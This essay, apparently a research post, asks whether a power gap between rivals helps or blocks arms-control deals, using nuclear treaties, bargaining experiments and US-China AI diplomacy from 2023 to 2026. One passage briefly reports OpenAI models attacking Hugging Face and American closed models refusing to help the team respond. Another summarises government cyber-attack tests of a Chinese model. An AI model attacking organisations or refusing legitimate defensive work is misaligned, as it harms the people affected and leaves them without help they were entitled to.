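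The American missiles began arriving in late 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out, returned in 1985, and in December 1987 accepted the limit of zero they had earlier rejected. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

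In this case the state that was ahead, the Soviet Union, gave up more, and it did so as its lead was shrinking. The new American missiles, some of which could strike Soviet territory within minutes, had made having no agreement worse for the Soviet Union. Setting the limit at zero also let the two sides avoid a dispute over ratios like the one in 1921. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and wanted to spend less on the arms race, so the American deployment may have mattered less than the change of leader.

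The two sides signed the deal despite their distrust. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union was still violating the ABM Treaty at the time with a large radar in Siberia, a dispute the two sides settled only in 1989.

### Uncertainty about an adversary's intentions

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that American and Soviet doubts about each other probably made the INF Treaty possible. In September 1987, American officials met Reagan in a Miami hotel and disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran.

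Vaynman identified about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. In her theory, a state is unsure whether its adversary has a strong or a weak incentive to cheat, and political upheaval in the adversary's country makes the state less sure of its earlier judgment. A state that had expected cooperation may then *hedge* by replacing an informal understanding with a written agreement and some exchange of information. A state that had expected cheating may *risk* an agreement, but only with intrusive inspections.

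For example, suppose an agreement is worth 1 if the adversary is honest and −2 if it cheats. Inspections cost 0.3 but reduce the loss from cheating to 0.2.

| Chance that the adversary is honest | Value without inspections | Value with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.7 | −0.38 | No agreement |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.1 | Agreement with inspections |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.58 | Cooperation without inspections |

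Both trusting and distrustful states move toward an inspected agreement as they become less certain whether the other side is honest. A state whose estimate of the chance of honesty rises from 10 to 50 percent has become more trusting, while one whose estimate falls from 90 to 50 percent has become less trusting. It may therefore be misleading to credit uncertainty for the agreements that hostile states reach, when they have in fact begun to see some chance that the other side is honest.

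Vaynman's theory concerns uncertainty about whether the other side would comply, while Forethought's insurance argument concerns uncertainty about who will win. These can change independently. If the United States pulled far ahead in AI, there would be little doubt about who was winning, but a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could still make each side reconsider whether the other would keep a deal. Vaynman's theory therefore offers some hope for an agreement when the gap is wide, though it suggests that the opportunity would come from domestic politics, whose timing negotiators can't control.

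### China and three-way nuclear talks

China has long refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear weapons, on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. This gap of about six to one is somewhat wider than the Soviet Union's disadvantage in missiles when it refused a freeze, and China is also expanding its arsenal, as the Soviet Union was then.

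New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. President Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension, and his administration wanted China to take part. China answered that its forces were on a different scale and that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage.

A shared ceiling at the New START level would have left China free to build for years, so its refusal is not simply an objection to a freeze. China would also have had to let inspectors see a force small enough to be vulnerable. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) makes a similar point about South Asia, where small arsenals make it harder to allow monitoring without weakening security. Weisiger also thinks that none of the great powers has been frightened into badly wanting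 a deal, as they were after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that each worries that looking eager will lead the others to demand more. Egel and Vaynman add that terms acceptable to two of the three countries might not suit the third.

In 2021 The National Interest predicted that arms control would achieve nothing worthwhile until China's arsenal reached parity, around the end of the decade. That date now looks too early, because American officials expect China to have just over 1,000 warheads by 2030. If China took the same approach to AI, it would delay agreeing to limits until it had caught up. But by most estimates it is only months behind in AI, so the wait could be much shorter than for nuclear arms.

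### Negotiations between unequal parties

Research on negotiations outside arms control offers more evidence that unequal parties can negotiate well. In *Power and Negotiation* (2000), the political scientist William Zartman and the psychologist Jeffrey Rubin collected case studies of mostly unequal talks, including Canada's with the United States over free trade, Nepal's with India over water and Andorra's with the European Community over trade. They concluded that parties who saw themselves as unequal often negotiated more effectively than equals. Equals tended to get stuck defending their status, while in unequal pairs both sides knew their roles, and the weaker side could gain leverage from allies, rules or the stronger side's need for a deal. Rubin and Bert Brown had concluded the opposite in a 1975 survey of laboratory research.

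These cases differ from an AI race because the weaker party could never become a rival. Canada could not overtake the United States, and Andorra was no threat to anyone, so the stronger party could be generous without endangering itself.

In *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991), James Morrow argued that states join military alliances for either security or autonomy, meaning the freedom to pursue changes they want. A strong state can protect a weak one and receive bases or influence over its policy in return. Because each gets something different, Morrow expected unequal alliances to form more easily and last longer than equal ones. Data on alliances since 1815 supported his prediction about how long they last. The naval treaty of 1922 involved a little of this kind of exchange, since Japan wanted safety near home and the United States wanted a larger fleet overall. It is less obvious what the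 United States and China could exchange over AI, because both want to lead in the same technology.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the outside options while holding everything else constant. In 1982 Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer gave pairs of people $14 to divide if they agreed. If they didn't, one of them, chosen by a coin toss, could take $12 and leave the other with nothing. By the logic of the bargaining range, the favoured player should never have accepted less than $12. Pairs usually took $7 each. When the experimenters later had players win the favoured position in a game and told them they had earned it, the winners usually kept much more. A government that believed it had earned its lead in AI would presumably behave more like these winners.

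Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton (1989) had pairs bargain over £7 that shrank by a tenth after each rejected offer. One player could quit and receive nothing, £2 or £4, depending on the version. The £2 option made little difference because an equal split was already better than quitting. The £4 option raised that player's share to roughly £4, not the £5.50 they would have received if the pair had split the remaining £3 equally. This resembles Powell's finding that a threat affects bargaining only if carrying it out would beat the status quo. In an AI negotiation, a state's lead might similarly have little effect on the terms until it made racing more attractive to that state than an equal deal.

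Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich (2013) varied what each player would receive if the talks failed. The terms moved in the expected direction but by much less than theory predicted, even when the sum at stake was four times as large. A concern for fairness could explain the result, but ordinary risk aversion could not.

People with unequal stakes can also disagree about what is fair. In experiments by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, published in 1982, two players divided 100 lottery tickets that gave each a chance at a different prize, $20 for one and $5 for the other. When both knew the prizes, agreements clustered around an equal split of the tickets and a split that gave 20 to the first player and 80 to the second, so that each could expect $4. Governments negotiating limits on AI can have the same dispute, since one can call for equal ceilings while another wants equal results.

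Inequality may also make deals worse for both sides. Elizabeth Mannix and Margaret Neale (1993) had pairs negotiate over several issues at once, so they could gain by trading concessions. Pairs with equally good alternatives to a deal reached deals worth more in total than unequal pairs, which contradicts Zartman and Rubin's cases.

Most of these experiments involved students, small sums and agreements that the experimenter enforced. No concession improved the other side's alternatives to a deal. The experiments therefore help explain how people judge fair terms, but they provide almost no evidence about commitment problems.

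### Counting the refusals

A list of treaties contains only the negotiations that succeeded. Vaynman's 225 agreements average fewer than one a year over three centuries, and most rivalries never produced an agreement. Including some well-known cases in which states refused to agree makes the comparison fairer.

| Proposal | State that was or felt behind | What it seems to have expected without a deal | Response |
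|---|---|---|---|
| Naval ratio, 1921 | Japan | To fall further behind | Accepted |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Soviet Union | To catch up | Refused |
| Launcher freeze, 1972 | United States | To fall further behind for five years | Accepted |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982 | United States | To catch up by rearming | Refused |
| Three-way nuclear talks since 2019 | China | To catch up | Refused |

In these cases, the direction of the gap predicts whether states signed better than its size does. Japan was further behind in 1921 than the United States was in 1972, yet both signed because they expected to do worse by waiting. But five famous cases are a very small sample, and it is easy to infer a government's earlier expectations wrongly from what it later built. Three of the five also involved Washington and Moscow dealing with each other, so the cases are hardly independent.

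The table covers only the state that was behind. There is less evidence on whether a frontrunner with a growing lead will limit itself. The United States did so in 1922, when it gave up a naval lead it was about to win. Half a century later, it did not limit multiple-warhead missiles, in which it led. In 1922 voters and Congress wanted to save money. That pressure is weaker in AI as long as private companies pay for most of the development.

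Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to spot than a new battleship or missile silo, and a lead in AI may be worth more than a lead in warships or missiles. In 1971 Nixon told Congress that small numerical advantages in nuclear forces had "little military relevance", because each side could already destroy the other. The superpowers reached parity at about the same time as they lost much of their reason to want a lead, so it is unclear from SALT which change made agreement possible. If it was mainly the weaker reason to want a lead, two countries with equally good AI might still refuse limits as long as each believed that a few months' lead could be decisive.

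## The United States and China, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Since then, Chinese models have moved closer in quality to American ones, while China's share of the world's AI chips has shrunk. The two governments have announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and spoken in favour of keeping humans in charge of weapons, but they have not agreed to any limit on AI development.

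### The gap in models

Some experts put the United States three years or more ahead of China in AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). The lead looked more like months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and it seemed to have shrunk to weeks when Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models in July 2026.

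The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds a steadier gap. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The early estimates of three years were therefore probably too high.

Other estimates vary with the model, the tests and the date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and worked out how long ago a proprietary model had first reached the same score. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so this is a rough measure of the gap between the countries. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, directly compared DeepSeek V4 with American models.

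| Date | Chinese model | Source of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Raschka | 130 days |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek's own results | About 2 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Raschka | 95 days |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 93 days |

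The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 differ because they are based on different tests. CAISI included some tests it had kept private, and fixed its list before seeing any results. On a private test of converting software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent.

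The same gap can look tiny when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in April 2026, the month of CAISI's tests. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record.

CAISI's scale helps explain this. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. But if DeepSeek V4 solves a task 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can do better by less than three percentage points, so a test that has become easy for both models hides most of the gap between them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make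 a related point in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that every benchmark suits a particular era and no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years.

The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of writing attack code for a web browser's software, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models managed about 20 times. However, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a British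 government finding that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The gap a diplomat sees before a summit also depends heavily on who released a model most recently. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in 29 days because no better open model appeared. In October it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index from the same testing company, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap between open and closed models as resetting with every release cycle.

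### Chips, electricity and customers

The gap in computing power is much wider. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's known AI chip clusters and China had about 15 percent, shares that the bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) was still using the following February. Newer estimates give China a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025.

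These figures variously count known clusters, the location of chips and the ownership of chips, so together they don't show a trend. The ownership data do show China's share falling over time, but they leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. If so, Chinese companies' true share was closer to 7 or 8 percent. That correction is very uncertain, because estimates of smuggling range from the equivalent of 290,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to 1.6 million. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, so they can use more computing power than they own.

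China's domestic chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) argues that export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall from about 4 percent of Nvidia's to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The data centre has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and will probably remain far behind until at least 2028.

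China leads the United States in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think its huge power construction programme could help it narrow the AI gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to use, but a country still needs enough chips to use that power.

The size of the gap in deployment depends on whether one measures revenue or users. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. People can run those models on their own machines without paying the developer, so revenue understates how widely the models are used.

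Of the two main gaps, the one in models gives Beijing a reason to wait, while the one in chips may give it a reason to negotiate. In the arms control cases, states refused limits when they expected to catch up and accepted them when they expected to fall behind. A Chinese leader would expect to catch up in models but might expect to fall behind in chips.

The gap may also have begun to widen in November 2026. Within a few weeks, Washington and American AI companies moved against chip smuggling, Chinese use of rented chips, and the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), the technology commentator Michael Parekh describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six. It is too early to see this in released models, because companies trained them largely before the new restrictions.

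### What the two governments have agreed

| Date and place | Result on AI | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside, California | Agreement to hold government talks | Both governments |
| May 2024, Geneva | One day of talks | Both governments, in separate accounts |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| May 2026, Beijing | Discussion of guardrails | Mainly American officials |
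| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | The White House, and China's commerce ministry on the talks |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should take part in major military decisions, and "joint guardrails" are needed | American officials |

None of these results is a signed bilateral agreement. The closest the two countries came was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a statement on AI risks that they endorsed with 26 other countries and the European Union. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the summit's declaration but the United States refused.

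At the Geneva talks, American officials raised China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The talks produced no joint statement. The Lima statement was more substantial because both governments published it, although neither offered any way to check it.

The Beijing meeting produced warmer language. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

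The Washington summit in September had the clearest results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue was to meet again by November. The announcement did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that China's commerce ministry confirmed that week that the two countries had held their "first" dialogue on AI, apparently not counting Geneva.

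The Shenzhen results rest mostly on what American officials told reporters. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. China said more generally that AI should stay "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

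### Whether agreement followed the gap

What happened in 2025 does not fit the idea that a shrinking gap makes agreement easier. Early that year, DeepSeek's R1 showed that Chinese companies were months rather than years behind. Yet the two countries reached no AI agreement that year, and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, which China signed. Their statement on nuclear weapons came two months before R1, when the American lead looked larger.

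American and Chinese officials were already discussing guardrails in May 2026, two months before Kimi K3 narrowed the gap. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) notes that on 14 May Trump invited President Xi to the September summit. Kimi K3's release in July therefore did not start the talks that preceded September's incident channel, though the narrower gap may have made Washington take the channel more seriously.

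Events in 2026 also fit poorly with the claim that dominance brings agreement. In May, when CAISI's latest estimate put the American lead at eight months, Bessent cited that lead as the reason for Beijing's interest. By September many Americans thought the lead had nearly disappeared, yet China agreed to more than it had in May.

Part of the difficulty is that a frontrunner can accept these agreements without giving up any of its lead, so neither theory helps much in predicting whether it will. Bessent made nearly the same point about Shenzhen when he said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The power gap should matter most for limits on AI development, which the two governments have not seriously negotiated.

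### Whether the lead reduced American interest in limits

Trump's remarks in September 2026 are the best evidence that the power gap made an AI agreement harder to reach. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, a few hours before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). In November, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

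These statements show that the administration values being ahead and dislikes limits, but not that it dislikes limits because it is ahead. A government might refuse limits because it has a comfortable lead and expects to win, or because its lead is shrinking and it is afraid of losing. Trump made his remarks two months after Kimi K3, so the second motive is at least as plausible. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to race is also strongest when the competitors are close.

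The Biden administration's record also counts against the theory. Its officials probably had a larger lead over China than their successors, yet they sought the Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear weapons. They also tightened the chip controls, so they did care about staying ahead. In this small sample, the United States was no less interested in talking about AI safety when its lead was larger.

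In the week of Trump's "leave it exactly where it is" post, Bessent was privately proposing that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg takes this as a sign that the administration's diplomacy and its public posture don't fully match. Most likely, the administration would accept communication but not constraint. That position is expected of a frontrunner, but also of a president who dislikes international regulation regardless of who is ahead.

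### Other explanations

Distrust is an obvious candidate. Shortly before the Beijing summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Washington had also sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as a Chinese agent. The summit still went ahead, so distrust didn't stop the two governments from talking, but it could easily stop either from accepting a limit if it couldn't verify that the other was complying.

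Verification would matter for the same kind of agreement. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China is using its computing power without better information about who the users are. If China declared its stock of chips under a treaty, American inspectors would start out unsure whether to expect 290,000 smuggled chips or more than five times as many. Washington and Moscow argued about inspectors when they negotiated over nuclear tests in 1963, but the American and Chinese governments never got that far. The difficulty of verification may have discouraged them from negotiating such an agreement, but it did not prevent the pledges about human control, which are almost impossible to verify.

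Domestic politics explains some changes that the power gap does not. The American refusal in Paris came three weeks after Trump took office, and the technology had barely changed since the Lima statement. CSIS thinks Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls, partly because of economic problems at home. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. China may therefore have welcomed AI talks less for their own sake than as part of a relationship that could give it chips and time. This would also explain why trade negotiators have handled so much of the AI diplomacy.

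The evidence on company lobbying is mixed. On 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Amodei wanted to begin with commitments every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify them. Roytburg reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not share their position. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the council that the greater danger was a few companies controlling AI. When OpenAI's models attacked his company that summer, American closed models refused to help his team respond, so the team used an open Chinese model.

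The administration adopted the least demanding part of Amodei and Altman's programme, a channel for reporting incidents, and ignored their calls for a slower pace. This suggests that the leading companies did not dictate American policy. Lobbying by companies that opposed limits could still have mattered, but the president already opposed limits and needed little persuading.

The two governments may also disagree about where AI is heading. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and are more interested in what AI can do for the country. A government that doubts superintelligence is near has little reason to make concessions to limit it, and would worry less about being seven months behind. This explanation fits the Chinese scientists who resisted a slowdown, and it doesn't depend on the gap between the two countries. It fits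 less well with the Chinese security minister's warnings about AI that same September, though he was more worried about threats to the regime than about losing control of a superintelligence.

Fear after AI incidents is the explanation that best fits the timing. In the weeks before the Washington summit, Amodei called for a slowdown after the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety, and another put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 percent. The summit then created a channel for incidents, the kind of measure a frightened government would want. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. However, guardrails were on the agenda in May, before most of these events, and the fear did not lead either government to accept a limit. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want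 to avoid a catastrophe but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Judging by the dates alone, fear and domestic politics seem to fit these events better than the size of the power gap. The gap may still explain why neither government proposed more.

### Why these three years cannot settle the question

The table of meetings contains only six results, fewer than the explanations proposed for them, and several are stages of the same conversation. With so few results, people can support almost any theory by choosing a measure of the gap that fits it. Those who think narrowing gaps help states reach agreement can cite Kimi K3 and the September summit, while those who think dominance helps can cite the American share of chips.

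Between late 2024 and early 2025, the gap changed with DeepSeek's release of R1 and the United States changed presidents, so nobody can tell which change ended the cooperation of the Biden years. Causation also runs both ways. The United States restricted chip exports because it feared the gap would narrow, and the restrictions then affected both the gap and China's willingness to talk.

Finally, the gap has varied too little to test the theories well. The United States led throughout, by somewhere between a few weeks and 14 months. The theories differ most about situations in which one country is clearly on course for a decisive strategic advantage, China is ahead, or the two are securely level, and none of these has occurred.

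They do make different predictions about what happens next.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| A frontrunner loses interest in limits | Washington offers less as its lead grows and more as China catches up |
| Dominance brings agreement | China accepts more detailed American terms as the chip restrictions begin to hurt |
| Uncertainty about the winner helps | A deal to share AI's benefits becomes harder once one country is clearly winning |
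| Trailing states wait if they expect to catch up | China becomes more willing if the November restrictions convince it that it is falling behind |
| Distrust | Talks stall after spying or hacking scandals, whatever the test scores |
| Verification | Joint trials of monitoring come before any limit |
| Domestic politics | Positions change soon after a change of leaders or of their priorities |
| Company lobbying | American policy moves when the large companies agree with one another |
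| Different beliefs about AI | Limits become possible once both governments expect dangerous AI soon |
| Fear after incidents | Quick, narrow agreements follow each serious incident |

Several of these could be true together. A wider American lead might make China more eager for an agreement and the United States less eager. The number of agreements would then not change much, but China would start making the proposals. So it helps to track who asks for what, as well as whether a deal results.

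Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are likely to focus on tariffs and the trade truce. Even a modest published text on AI would be informative. If it contained only Chinese commitments, it would favour the view that dominance leads to agreement. If it also limited American AI development, just after Washington had tightened its controls on chips, it would count against the idea that a frontrunner won't bind itself.

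Trump's term runs until January 2029. If the gap widens or closes sharply before then and Xi is still in office, how the same two leaders respond could provide a better test.
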